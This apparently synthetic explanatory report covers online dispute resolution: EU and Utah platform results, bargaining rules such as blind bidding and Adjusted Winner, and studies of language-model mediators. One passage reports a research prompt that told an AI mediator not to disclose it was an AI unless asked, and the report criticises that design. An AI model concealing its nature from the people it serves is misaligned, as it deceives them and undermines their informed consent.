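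Some disputes were resolved even though the trader did not reply on the platform. In the survey for 2020, 20% of consumers said their dispute had been resolved, on the platform or elsewhere. The Commission redesigned the site, reworded its messages and tested other changes, but concluded that no redesign would guarantee more replies from traders. Large marketplaces had meanwhile built their own complaint systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), the platform stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed on 20 July.

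### When silence has a price

Utah's approach was much tougher. From September 2018, defendants in small claims cases at one court had 14 days to log in or opt out, or they risked a default judgment, a ruling against them for not responding. Plaintiffs faced a lighter penalty. LawNext's *Utah Courts Begin Unique ODR Pilot Small Claims Cases Tomorrow* (2018) explains that a plaintiff who failed to log in within seven days had the case dismissed without prejudice, so they could file again.

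*The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform* (Butler, Mauet and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 36% of defendants logged in and only 23 users had opted out. Most defendants had therefore neither accepted nor refused the process. Many may not have known about it. In a practice test, none of four people could type the web address on the court papers into a phone. Half of the cases that both sides joined ended in a settlement or voluntary dismissal on the platform, which is roughly 18 in every 100 of all cases.

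The Markup compared court records from before and after the change. In West Valley City, the share of cases ending in default rose from 43% to 59%. Nearly all of the increase came from businesses' claims, while the rate for claims by individuals stayed at about one in five. In Orem, the only other court with enough data, the rate instead fell from 51% to 46%. The comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in which debts the lenders sued over.

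Officials described more favorable results. In Law360's *Can Online 'Pajama Courts' Reshape Justice?*, a Utah judge said defaults had fallen from 71% to 54%. His starting figure differs so much from The Markup's that the two presumably measure different things. *NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* (2020), from the National Center for State Courts, found fewer in-person hearings and reported that most cases finished five weeks sooner on average. But default judgments also finish cases quickly, so speed is weak evidence that defendants benefited.

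Defaults are also common without ODR. They made up 94% of county court judgments in England and Wales between April and June 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*. Only a comparison with similar cases can show whether a platform makes things better or worse, and good comparisons are scarce. In *Online Dispute Resolution of Low-Level Court Proceedings*, Greiner, Danser and Gu (2023) describe two attempted randomised trials that both broke down, and argue that the claimed benefits have not yet been proven empirically.

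In Texas, ODR was officially compulsory, but every case sent to the platform already had a trial date. Of 2,148 cases filed in the pilot year, defendants answered 698, and the court sent 341 of those to the platform. Both sides used it in 81 cases. The court told defendants about ODR only after they had answered the claim, so the programme could do little to reduce defaults by those who never answered. About 73% of the 81 cases ended before trial, a similar share to cases that had not used the platform.

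British Columbia's figures are more encouraging. Respondents who ignore a claim there can also lose by default, but the share of small claims ending in default or another failure to comply fell from 39% in 2018/19 to 22% in 2024/25. Responding online is free, and people can also respond by post, by phone or at 65 government offices, though over 99% use the online service. The tribunal says it has worked to improve response rates, but its figures do not show which measure helped. It cancelled 73 of the 83 default or non-compliance decisions that people challenged in 2024/25, generally because the respondent had never received the notice. Other respondents may also have missed the notice but not challenged the decision.

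### Requiring a reply without requiring a deal

Voluntary platforms can report flattering results because cooperative people choose them. Rechtwijzer's 60% completion rate is weak evidence of how the platform would work for couples who stayed away, and HiiL acknowledges that self-selection makes its user ratings hard to compare with those for ordinary divorces. Compulsory schemes bring in some of the people who would avoid a voluntary platform. But a borrower who logs in to avoid a default judgment has not freely chosen an AI mediator, even if they can still reject every proposal.

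One compromise is to require a party to answer an invitation to negotiate but let it refuse. Under the revised EU directive, traders will normally have 20 working days to tell a dispute body whether they will take part, and the body can treat silence as a refusal. Member states have until mid-2028 to adopt the necessary laws (Werneck, 2026, *New Rules On Dispute Resolution For E-Commerce*). Countries may also make participation mandatory for traders, as Denmark and Hungary had already done by 2023. The trader, who usually wrote the contract, must then take part if the consumer chooses to.

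Who sends the invitation may also matter. The Commission's 2023 report found that, in most member states, an average of 10% or fewer of traders refuse when a consumer approaches a dispute body, while 80 to 85% of complaints on the EU platform went unanswered. The comparison is rough, partly because some countries require traders to take part, but a request from a known dispute body is probably harder to ignore than an automatic email.

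Defendants are safer if a case goes to an ordinary hearing when they don't respond. The Markup found that other US jurisdictions it examined either did this or made ODR entirely voluntary. Defaulting to a hearing takes up court time, makes claimants wait, and helps only defendants who would attend. The National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Protection and Court Sponsored Online Dispute Resolution in Collection Lawsuits* (2023) also urges courts to keep other ways of taking part. A private platform should close the case if the other party doesn't respond. If its contract sends the case to arbitration instead, a missed email could harm someone as much as a missed summons did in Utah.

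Samantha Thompson, whom a payday lender sued in 2021, was one of the people who missed the notice about ODR, which was in the middle of the third page of her court papers. She lost by default, owed about $995 including costs, and had money taken from her wages. She told The Markup that she would have liked to negotiate a payment plan. The lender's owner said she had accepted plans as low as $10 a month from borrowers who logged in.

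## Setting the rules of bargaining

Once both sides have joined a platform, they need rules on who makes offers, what the other side can see and when the talks end. These rules affect the price, how long the talks take and whether the parties settle at all. The contractor in the earlier example would accept $12,000 and the homeowner would pay $15,000, but under some reasonable procedures they still end up in court.

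### Alternating offers

Most people know this procedure as haggling. The contractor asks for $19,000, the homeowner offers $8,000, and they take turns until one accepts the other's latest figure or gives up. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) tests AI models on a version in which neither side knows the other's limit or whether a zone of possible agreement exists, so they have to infer both from the offers.

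Offers therefore carry information, and people can fake it. If the contractor comes down to $16,000, then $14,500, then $14,000, the shrinking steps suggest a limit not far below, but a contractor who would take $12,000 can shrink the steps on purpose. Delay can also mislead. In the model from *Bargaining with incomplete information*, bargainers who expect a larger gain are more impatient and agree sooner, so a slow reply suggests that the sender has little to gain from a deal. The contractor can give that impression by leaving a message unanswered for three days, which prolongs the dispute.

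Moving first can be a large advantage when there are few turns. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same AI model play buyer and seller. When each side knew the other's price limit and the exchange was limited to one offer and one reply, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 97.3% of the gain as the seller when it made the offer and 0.4% when it replied. With six messages, the figures were 74.5% and 32.6%. But xAI's Grok 4.7 took 98.7% and 17.4% even with six messages, so extra turns don't reliably fix the problem. The gap would probably be smaller between a human contractor and homeowner, because people sometimes reject an insulting offer out of anger.

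### Blind bidding

Blind bidding, the method behind Cybersettle, needs a test for whether the hidden bids produce a deal and a formula for the price. In the simplest form, there is a deal if the payer's offer is at least as high as the claimant's demand.

Cybersettle compared the insurer's first offer with the claimant's first demand, then the second with the second, and so on, typically within 30 days. Pinsent Masons' *On line mediator settles 125 million dispute* reports that overlapping bids settled at the midpoint. In one passage of the patent by Burchetta and Brofman, they settle at the claimant's demand instead. If the homeowner bids $15,000 and the contractor asks $12,000, the price is $13,500 under the first rule and $12,000 under the second.

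Secrecy does not make people bid honestly, because under the midpoint rule a party's own bid still helps to set the price. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, worked out how far rational bidders would hold back. Let v be the most the payer would pay and c the least the claimant would accept, measured so that 0 is nothing and 1 is the full claim. Each knows their own limit and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. There is one round, and overlapping bids settle at the midpoint. In equilibrium, where each side's bidding is the best reply to the other's:

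- the payer bids 2v/3 + 1/12
- the claimant asks 2c/3 + 1/4

In the contractor's case, 1 represents $20,000, so v is 0.75 and c is 0.6. The homeowner bids 0.583, or about $11,667, and the contractor asks for 0.65, or $13,000. The talks fail because the bid is below the asking price, although there was $3,000 to share.

Raising the bid benefits the homeowner only up to $11,667. At that point, the homeowner already expects to settle with half of all possible contractors, those with limits of $10,000 or less. Adding $100 to the bid would raise the midpoint by $50 in those cases, for an average cost of $25. It would also raise the chance of a deal by 0.75 percentage points, and each extra deal would save the homeowner about $3,333, for an average gain of $25.

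The bids meet only if 2v/3 + 1/12 is at least 2c/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to v − c ≥ 1/4. For a $20,000 claim, the limits must overlap by at least $5,000.

On average the rule does better than the contractor's case suggests. When v exceeds c by an amount d, the density of that difference is 1 − d. The average possible gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6 of the claim, or $3,333 per dispute, counting disputes where no deal is possible as zero. Blind bidding captures the gain only when d is at least 1/4, which averages 9/64 of the claim, or about $2,812. That is 27/32, or 84%, of the possible gain, even though the rule loses 44% of the possible deals, because the lost deals are the ones with the least to gain.

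All this assumes that both sides know the range of limits and do the arithmetic. A building firm with 200 cases a year might, but a homeowner with one probably won't. Suppose homeowners type their true limits and the firm has noticed. The firm's best ask is then (1 + 2c)/3, or $14,667, and against an honest bid of $15,000 the price is $14,833. That is almost as lopsided as the $14,900 proposal that worried the overseer earlier, even though the software has treated both sides identically.

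Leaked limits make the results worse. Erdogan and colleagues also tested sealed bids in small markets of three buyers and three sellers, with each matched pair trading at the midpoint of their bids. When the AI models learned everyone's exact limits, and not just their ranking, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less. Grok 4.7 had secured 97.4% of the possible gains when it knew only the ranking, but managed just 62.1% with the exact limits. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the share dropped from 94.6% to 64.1%.

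Even announcing a deal can reveal one side's limit to the other. When bids overlap on InstantSettle, a service for legal disputes, the service reveals the midpoint. In its own example, one side bids £12,000 and the other £10,000. The side that bid £12,000 can work out from the £11,000 midpoint that the other would have taken £10,000. This is harmless if the midpoint immediately binds both sides, but if either could still back out, a party could bid high to discover the other's figure and then withdraw.

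### How Smartsettle changes the formula

Smartsettle ONE, the single-issue product from the Canadian company described earlier, is designed to discourage parties from holding back concessions. *Resolving Insurance Claims with Smartsettle ONE* (Thiessen and Holt, 2017), a paper by the product's developers, works through an invented disability claim. Each side has one bid that the other can see on a slider and one that is secret. In the first session, the claimant secretly comes down to $55,000 and the insurer goes up to only $40,000. At the start of the next, the claimant declares it the final session and drops to $48,000. The insurer, caught off guard, jumps to $54,000.

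Smartsettle weights each side's final bid by how far that side moved in the last session, so the price lands nearer the bid of whoever moved further. The claimant moved $7,000 to a final bid of $48,000, and the insurer moved $14,000 to a final bid of $54,000, so the price is (7 × 48,000 + 14 × 54,000)/21, or $52,000. A midpoint rule would give $51,000, so the claimant gets an extra $1,000 for having been reasonable sooner.

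The formula treats an early concession the same as a refusal to concede. Suppose the claimant had secretly bid $54,000 in the first session and never moved. A last move of zero gives the claimant's bid no weight and the insurer's bid full weight, so with the same final bid from the insurer, the price would have been $54,000. A stubborn claimant therefore does better than the helpful one in the example, provided the insurer still makes its jump.

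There is little independent evidence on how people behave under these rules. Law Gazette reports one encouraging case, in which a mediator claims the tool settled a dispute of about £2,000 over course fees in the online court for England and Wales. The settlement came within an hour of first use, after telephone mediation had failed.

### A mediator's proposal

Here the mediator proposes the terms and each side privately accepts or rejects them. There is a deal only if both accept. In the safest version, a party who rejects never learns whether the other accepted.

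Suppose the platform always proposes half the claim, whatever the parties say. They then settle only if the payer's limit is at least 1/2 and the claimant's is at most 1/2. That happens a quarter of the time, and in those cases their limits differ by 1/2 on average, so the rule yields an average of 1/8 of the claim per dispute. This is 75% of the maximum possible 1/6, compared with 84% for blind bidding.

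In return for the lost 9 points, nobody has a reason to lie. The homeowner cannot change the price by pretending to be poor, and rejecting a good price only loses the deal. This holds whatever the other side does and however clever they are. *Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) showed that prices posted in advance are essentially the only rules with this property. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) reached a similar result for bargainers who reason only a few steps ahead. If the designer can't tell how sophisticated each one is, only posted prices drawn at random keep them honest. For a platform that serves both building firms and first-time users, this seems a better argument for fixed proposals than any average result.

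A fixed price of $10,000, half the claim, fails in the contractor's case because the contractor would refuse it. The platform could instead take the price from any source that the parties' bargaining statements cannot influence, such as an independent quote. If an inspector puts the defects at $6,500, the platform could propose $13,500, which both parties would accept. Records of past cases could also help set the price. McAfee (2007) proved in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that if the median payer's limit is above the median claimant's, any fixed price between the two secures at least half of the possible gain.

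When an AI mediator bases its proposal on what the parties tell it in private, a party can gain by misstating its limit. Suppose the mediator asks each side for its limit and, if the answers overlap, proposes the midpoint. If the homeowner honestly says $15,000 and the other side honestly says $12,000, the proposal is $13,500. If the homeowner says $13,000 instead, it falls to $12,500. This is the same as blind bidding, except that it takes place in conversation. Calculating parties would again say $11,667 (the homeowner) and $13,000 (the other side) and get no deal.

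The AI mediator could propose the midpoint even when the answers don't overlap. From those two figures it would suggest $12,333, which both would accept. But parties who expect this have even less reason for restraint, because they can exaggerate and still refuse a bad proposal. Under the model's assumptions, in one equilibrium, every contractor claims to need the full $20,000 and every homeowner claims to be able to pay nothing. The confidential interviews then give the AI mediator no useful information, and it proposes $10,000 every time.

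Most people would not go that far, but they risk meeting someone who does. If the homeowner truthfully says $15,000 and the contractor claims to need $14,800, the midpoint is $14,900.

Confidential information appeared more useful in an experiment by Erdogan and colleagues. In 30 invented markets with two goods, one copy of an AI model mediated between two others by proposing an exchange, which each privately accepted or rejected. When the mediator knew the bargainers' exact values, the four models tested came close to the maximum possible gain. When it knew only rankings or nothing, the bargainers did better by talking directly. But the researchers gave the mediator the true values, so the bargainers could not mislead it. A real AI mediator has only what the parties choose to tell it and any evidence it can check.

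### Why no formula settles every case

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that this problem has no general solution. The theorem covers two people bargaining over one indivisible thing for money. Each knows only their own limit, which reveals nothing about the other's. The limits could fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. Neither person minds risk, either can decline to take part if they expect to lose by it, and no outsider contributes money. Under those conditions, no bargaining rules can produce a deal every time one is possible.

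The obstacle is the money needed to make both sides truthful. One way to make the homeowner truthful is to charge them the contractor's limit, $12,000, so that their own answer affects only whether there is a deal. To make the contractor truthful, the platform would pay them the homeowner's limit, $15,000. Both would then tell the truth, but someone would have to cover the $3,000 difference. If each limit is equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to the full claim, the smallest subsidy that works averages 1/6 of the claim, or $3,333 per dispute, which equals the entire average gain from settling.

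The theorem covers any number of rounds and any software. A platform could ask people for their true limits, play the strategies they would have used in a more complicated procedure, and reach the same result. So the designer only has to consider rules under which people answer honestly. In the uniform case, the best such rule completes exactly the same deals as split-the-difference bidding. Another formula can change who gets the money but cannot raise the average above 84%, at least among people who calculate their best bids.

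Actual disputes may not meet the theorem's conditions. Independence looks doubtful, since the contractor and the homeowner are both guessing what the same judge would do with the same photographs. McAfee notes that related information can make fully efficient rules possible, but the known methods charge one party an amount that depends on the other's information, which consumers seem unlikely to accept. Fear of a trial could help more. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient deals become possible if people are sufficiently averse to risk. The theorem also fails if the parties' limits take only a few values. If every claimant's minimum is either $1,000 or $4,000 and every payer's maximum is either zero or $3,000, a posted price of $2,000 completes every possible deal.

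Myerson and Satterthwaite also considered a go-between who keeps the difference between what one side pays and the other receives. In the uniform case, the go-between earns the most by allowing a deal only when the payer's limit exceeds the recipient's by at least half the claim, which is $10,000 here. A platform should therefore not take its fee from that difference, because it would profit by blocking settlements where the gap between the limits is smaller.

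### One draft, revised until both accept

The contractor and the homeowner may have more to discuss than price. The mediator can then work from a single draft, writing a complete settlement and asking each side what is wrong with it. Neither side has to make an offer. The mediator keeps revising the draft and asking for criticism until no further change seems worth making. Then each side accepts or rejects the whole draft.

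Bargaining over a draft agreement can uncover gains that the parties would miss if they bid only on price. Suppose the contractor could repair the homeowner's cupboards for $800, while another builder would charge $2,000. Adding the repair to the draft and $1,400 to the price leaves each party $600 better off.

Criticism of a draft reveals what each side cares about, even if nobody names a limit, and people can exploit that too. The contractor may say that the repair costs $1,900 and ask for most of the homeowner's saving. Either side can object to a clause that doesn't bother them so they can concede it later. Whoever writes the first draft also has a good deal of power over the agenda, as with intake questions. A party who senses that the other is tired of revisions can keep asking for small changes.

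Smartsettle ONE uses a reduced version, in which the parties agree on the full text of the settlement except the amount, set a permitted range for it, and then bid. Thiessen and Holt admit that the drafting is hard to specify and depends on a trained facilitator's skill. Agreeing on the text first also matters for consent, because both sides know every other term before they bid and a winning bid cannot add an unexpected confidentiality clause.

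### Dividing several things with points

When a dispute is about who gets what, the drafter can use a formula for some of the work. The best-known example is Adjusted Winner, which Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed for dividing several divisible things between two people. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) sets out its steps.

Take an invented divorcing couple, Ana and Ben. Each spreads 100 points over what they own.

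| | House | Business | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's points | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Ben's points | 40 | 20 | 40 |

Each item first goes to whoever gave it more points. Ana gets the house and the business, worth 80 points to her, and Ben gets the savings, worth 40 to him. Ana is ahead, so the method moves property to Ben, starting with the item that has the lowest ratio of her points to his. The ratio is 50/40, or 1.25, for the house and 30/20, or 1.5, for the business, so the transfer starts with the house.

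If Ben receives a share x of the house, Ana has 80 − 50x points and Ben has 40 + 40x. Their totals are equal when 90x = 40, so Ben gets four-ninths of the house and each of them ends with about 57.8 points. In practice they would sell the house and share the money, or Ana would buy Ben out.

Splitting every item equally would have given each of them 50 points. If both assigned their points honestly, neither would prefer the other's share, no other division would make one better off without making the other worse off, and at most one item needs to be split. The method assumes that both are entitled to equal satisfaction. It also doesn't measure monetary value, so equal points may mean very unequal sums.

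The points have to stay secret. Suppose Ben learns Ana's and declares 49, 29 and 22, close to her list but with slightly more points on the savings. Ana still wins the house and the business, by 80 points to 22. Ben appears so far behind that 59% of the house has to move to him. He ends with 63.4 of his true points, and Ana ends with 50.7 of hers.

Ana's honesty still protected her, because declaring her true points guarantees her at least 50 of them whatever Ben declares. She would lose that guarantee if she also declared false points. Suppose she has seen Ben's true points and declares 41, 21 and 38 while he declares his false ones. The method now gives Ben the house and the business and Ana the savings, which is the wrong way round, and then moves four-ninths of the house to Ana. Each ends with 42.2 true points, less than the 50 they would each get by cutting everything in half.

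Aziz and colleagues prove that a suitable rule for ties limits the damage from lying. Any stable pair of declarations then leaves each side with at least half of their own points, and the two together with at least three-quarters of the honest total. But the proof assumes that each side knows the other's preferences completely, which may be nearly true of couples who have lived together for 20 years. An AI mediator can also enable strategic lying by telling Ben, in a summary, that Ana mostly cares about the house.

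Other formulas are unlikely to remove the temptation. *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) extends the result about posted prices to a buyer and a seller bargaining over several goods. If the rules involve no chance or outside money and leave nobody worse off than without a deal, only posted prices make honesty the best course whatever the other side does.

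### What to fix before the talks begin

Before anyone makes an offer, the overseer should make sure that four rules are in place and that both sides have seen them, because changing a rule after seeing the bids means choosing who benefits.

The first rule to set is the deadline. When the sides alternate offers, a fixed deadline gives great power to whoever makes the last one. On the same uniform assumptions as before, a homeowner with one take-it-or-leave-it offer would name half their own limit, or $7,500, and a contractor making the offer instead would demand $16,000. Neither offer would succeed in this case. On average, such offers secure 75% of the possible gain, the same as a fixed proposal of half the claim, but the side making the offer keeps two-thirds of what is secured. Ending the talks with simultaneous blind bids or a mediator's proposal is fairer. Any extension the overseer grants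 should apply to both sides.

The number of rounds needs a cap because every answer reveals something about what a party would accept. If an AI mediator bases each proposal on the previous votes, eight honest votes are enough to locate a party's limit on a $20,000 claim to within $80. Dyspute.ai allows up to 15 proposals. A party who understands how votes affect later proposals will reject good terms early on to see whether better ones follow, and blind bidding gives parties a similar reason to waste the early rounds. A later patent by Burchetta and Brofman adds a "power round" for cases in which the normal rounds fail, which could easily tempt parties to save their serious bids for it. A single final proposal avoids this problem but gives the mediator only one chance to find acceptable terms.

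Votes should stay hidden unless both sides accept. The software should not hint at them either, for example by telling the homeowner that a deal is "very close" after the contractor has said yes. The AI mediator should not use votes from failed proposals to choose the next price unless both parties know it will.

The rule for near misses can do the most damage because it can bind people to terms they would have refused. In one example from the Cybersettle patent, an offer below the demand still produces a deal at the midpoint if it is at least 70% of the demand or within $5,000 of it. If the homeowner enters $15,000 as a maximum and the contractor demands the full $20,000, the offer is 75% of the demand, so the homeowner owes $17,500. To be sure of paying no more than $15,000, the homeowner would have to enter about $12,350. The patent includes a calculator for this, and any platform with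 such a rule should show users the worst result a bid could produce before accepting it.

Smartsettle's version is safer because neither side goes beyond a figure it chose. Each side says how far it would stretch its bid to close a gap. If the bids are $45,000 and $55,000 and each side would stretch by $5,000, the case settles at $50,000. For wider gaps, Thiessen and Holt describe a further step, still in development in 2017, in which three neutral experts each name a fair amount without being influenced by the bidding. The outcome favours whichever side was closer to the middle of the three amounts. The platform should ask for separate consent to this step, as it should for a move to arbitration.

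An overseer can also create a near-miss rule by accident. Suppose the overseer phones both sides whenever their bids fall within $1,500 of each other. A firm with 200 cases a year will notice this and begin stopping $1,500 short of the other side's bid, but the homeowners won't notice because they have only one case each.

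## Having an AI mediator question the parties and make proposals

Once the bargaining rules are in place, the AI mediator usually questions each party in private and estimates what they care about. During the talks it decides when to speak, tones down hostile messages and proposes terms, and if the parties agree, it drafts the settlement. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, on people paid a few dollars to play a role or on AI models playing the parties.

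### Questioning each party in private

For the intake conversation, the software receives the claim, any documents and whatever the party types. It asks follow-up questions and writes a summary at the end. In the contractor's case, it might ask the homeowner which defects matter most and when they could pay.

Human mediators often skip this step. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive conversations before the first session in civil cases and 61% did so in family cases. They built software to hold these conversations, with four modules that all run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

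- The dialogue module talks to the party. Its prompt sets out eight phases, which run from building rapport through preferences, trade-offs and the other side's point of view to a closing message.
- The prediction module receives the conversation and estimates 11 things about the party, including priorities, emotional state and willingness to cooperate, with a confidence score for each. The dialogue module uses these estimates to guide the conversation.
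- The critic receives each message before the party sees it and approves or rejects it. It rejects any message with more than one question or more than three sentences.
- The summary module turns the finished conversation into a report for a human mediator, with the party's interests, the emotional themes and suggested topics for the joint session.

The prompt instructed the dialogue module not to mention AI when it introduced itself, although it had to answer honestly if asked. A real platform should remove that instruction, because people cannot consent to an AI mediator if they think it is a person.

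In the first study, 38 students prepared for a fictional dispute with two roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty of them talked to the software for eight to ten minutes, and 18 to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator rose in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 on a five-point scale with the software and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. Both groups also became more confident of an outcome that would suit everyone.

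Only the students who talked to a professional became significantly more confident about negotiating, while only those who used the software felt significantly better prepared to handle frustration and stick to their principles. Neither group felt significantly better prepared to understand the roommates' point of view, though understanding it is one of the main reasons to have such a conversation.

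The students rated themselves minutes after a short chat. The roommates did not exist, so no negotiation followed, and the ratings cannot show whether the students would have bargained better, whether the roommates would have found a deal fair or whether anyone would have kept to it. A person can also feel well prepared after a conversation because the mediator agreed with everything they said.

### Working out what each party cares about

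The prediction module was better than the professionals at estimating what the students wanted. Its root mean square error, a measure that counts large misses more heavily, was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the professionals.

Good estimates of the parties' preferences help a mediator find trades. If the homeowner would give up $500 to have a working kitchen by December, and the contractor has an idle crew next week, an early repair at a slightly higher price suits both. But the module estimated the preferences of students who had no reason to hide them. A contractor has reason to hide preferences, just as he would a reservation value, and may say that an idle crew is fully booked.

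Priorities can also change during the talks. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had people divide 100 points among the issues before a simulated dispute and state their preferences again afterwards. The two rankings agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.58. An AI mediator that relies on the intake conversation may therefore propose the wrong trade, so it should ask about priorities again before making a proposal.

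### Deciding when to speak

At this step, the software receives the conversation so far and decides whether to speak, sometimes by producing a score. Hale, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, using 1,782 recorded disputes in which people played the buyer and seller of a basketball jersey. After each exchange, OpenAI's GPT-4 rated the need for a mediator from one to ten without knowing how the dispute would end. Its ratings averaged 5.51 in disputes that ended in deadlock and 3.16 in those that settled. They were also higher when the parties later reported more frustration.

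The researchers then showed 106 observers an intervention by GPT-4 and one by a novice human mediator, without saying which was which. The observers preferred GPT-4's by 71 to 35 and rated its timing and reasons more highly. However, the comparison used only 20 disputes, and both GPT-4 and the novice had chosen to speak in all of them, so it left out the cases in which one of them wrongly interrupted or wrongly kept quiet. The disputes were already over, and the parties never read the messages.

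In a second study, novices mediated 98 live disputes, and GPT-4o later marked where it would have spoken. In the half of disputes where the novice's timing was closest to GPT-4o's, 11% ended in deadlock, compared with 29% in the other half. This is limited evidence that GPT-4o's timing helps prevent deadlock, because calm disputes are more likely to settle anyway, and they count as close matches when both the novice and the model would have said nothing.

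Hale and Gratch tested an AI mediator in live disputes. A small model, GPT-5 mini, scored the conversation after every message, and any score above seven prompted the larger GPT-5 to write a message. 164 people played the seller against an angry buyer played by GPT-4o, with either the AI mediator, a human novice as mediator or no mediator. Disputes ended in deadlock 47% of the time with the AI mediator, 54% without a mediator and 58% with a novice, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

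The AI mediator had a clearer effect on mood. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a zero-to-one scale after it intervened, but did not fall significantly after the novices did. Another AI model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed moderately with human ratings for anger but hardly at all for fear.

Intervening more often does not seem to help an AI mediator. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park et al., 2026) tested eight AI mediators on 40 simulated disputes, each run under 15 conditions, with AI models also playing the parties. It measured how much of the remaining gap to full agreement each mediator closed, compared with the same dispute without a mediator. The best, GPT-5.4-mini, closed 34%. Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B reacted fastest to setbacks but closed only 20% and 16%, because they intervened often without changing much. Both commercial models tested were small,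 cheap versions, and stronger ones exist.

The best time to intervene also depended on the dispute. In heated disputes, early interventions worked best, before the parties' positions hardened. In disputes with a long history or a third party, later interventions worked better, probably because a summary is most useful once there is a lot to summarise.

An AI model scored agreement in these simulations, so the results depend on its accuracy. The earlier simulation in *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge that scored every topic after every message. Yun and colleagues' judge scored a topic only when someone discussed it. Its scores correlated at 0.82 with those of human experts, compared with 0.37 for the earlier method.

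### Choosing what to say

A mediator who has decided to speak can ask a question, suggest a break, explain one side's view to the other or propose a solution. Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o short disputes and a list of 13 such interventions from a Canadian justice department guide, and it chose up to three for each dispute. Evaluators preferred its choice in 22 disputes and the human annotator's in 19, with nine ties, so the two were nearly even on this task. The reported 62% "better than or equivalent" includes the ties.

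GPT-4o did much better at writing the messages. Evaluators preferred its messages to the human annotators' in 60% of disputes and rated the two equal in another 24%. They marked humans down for blaming someone or proposing very specific solutions. In one dispute, one person had posted an embarrassing picture of another. The human annotator told the poster to delete it because keeping it was illegal, while GPT-4o suggested posting a different picture that both would find funny. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, which is friendlier. But if the law did require deletion, that message left out the most important thing the person in the picture needed to know.

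Losey, in *Can AI Replace Human Mediators?*, objects that none of the people in this experiment had experience as mediators, which the researchers acknowledge. They invented the disputes, wrote the human messages and judged the results. None of them was a native English speaker, which may have made GPT-4o's fluent prose look better than it was. Lawrence Kolin, a professional mediator whom Losey consulted, suspected that trained mediators would have misunderstood the disputes less often.

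The same objection applies to both studies with novices. Bergen and Kraus did use professionals, and the software and the humans performed about equally well. So the evidence supports using an AI mediator where the alternative is an untrained person or nobody, as is usual in a small dispute, but it is much less informative about replacing a good mediator.

### Rewording hostile messages

Here the software rewrites a party's draft in a calmer tone. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a language model reworded one person's messages in a heated political conversation. The other person had a better experience, and neither person changed their views.

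In a dispute over money, the sender should see the reworded message before it goes out. Suppose a contractor writes to a homeowner, "Pay by Friday or I'm suing, you crook." A good rewording removes the insult but keeps the deadline and the threat, because the homeowner needs to know about both. "I would appreciate payment soon" is more polite, but it would mislead the homeowner about the consequences of not paying by Friday. The platform should also keep the original so that an overseer can check what the software removed.

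An AI mediator can make a dispute calmer without settling it. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) gave 12 AI models 737 hostile threads from the discussion site Reddit. Each model judged the exchange, looking for unfair claims and the points where it escalated, then wrote a message to calm it down. When another AI model simulated the users' replies to some of these messages, the replies contained fewer toxic words but were almost as argumentative as before. Similarly, sellers in Hale and Gratch's study became less angry but did not settle significantly more often.

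Other AI models scored the 12 models' work against principles that human annotators had checked. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models scored highest, at 8.41 out of ten, but even the weakest, a very small open model, scored 7.81. The scores are too close together to be much use for choosing a mediator. A comparison with human-written interventions from an older collection was more informative. It showed that the AI messages were much longer and harder to read, and contained fewer questions.

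### Proposing terms

The software proposes a set of terms based on the conversation, any documents and its estimates of what each side wants.

An early system of this kind, the Habermas Machine (2024), worked on political disagreements. Members of a group wrote their opinions privately, and a language model drafted group statements. As Bergen and Kraus describe it, a second model then ranked the drafts by predicting how much each member would like them. Participants preferred the resulting statements to those written by a human mediator. But they only had to endorse a statement, whereas a party to a dispute may have to pay $13,500.

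In Hale and Gratch's experiment, GPT-5 suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the novices. Its suggestions were also more specific. For example, it proposed that the buyer either return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, or keep it for a partial refund, and that both sides update their reviews in either case. A typical novice told the parties that they would both "have to make some compromises".

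In disputes where the two sides cared about different things, and so could make trades, sellers scored more points with the AI mediator than with a novice mediator. The two sides' combined score showed the same pattern, but it just missed statistical significance. The researchers gave the AI and the novices both sides' preferences as points, an advantage the AI would not have on a real platform. The AI mediators in Yun and colleagues' simulations saw only the open conversation and had to infer each side's preferences from it.

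Yang and Nyarko tested proposals on pairs of real people, who negotiated the sale of a web domain by text chat. In half of the experiment, the pair's own deal was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately after they made a deal, then drafted a replacement. The replacement took effect only if both accepted it; otherwise, the original deal stood.

A mediator can get honest answers by questioning the parties after they have agreed on a deal. Before the price is fixed, a homeowner who admits to needing the kitchen by December gives the contractor a reason to charge more. Once they have agreed on $13,500, the contractor cannot use the deadline to reopen the price without the homeowner's consent. The homeowner can then mention the deadline, and the contractor can admit to having an idle crew.

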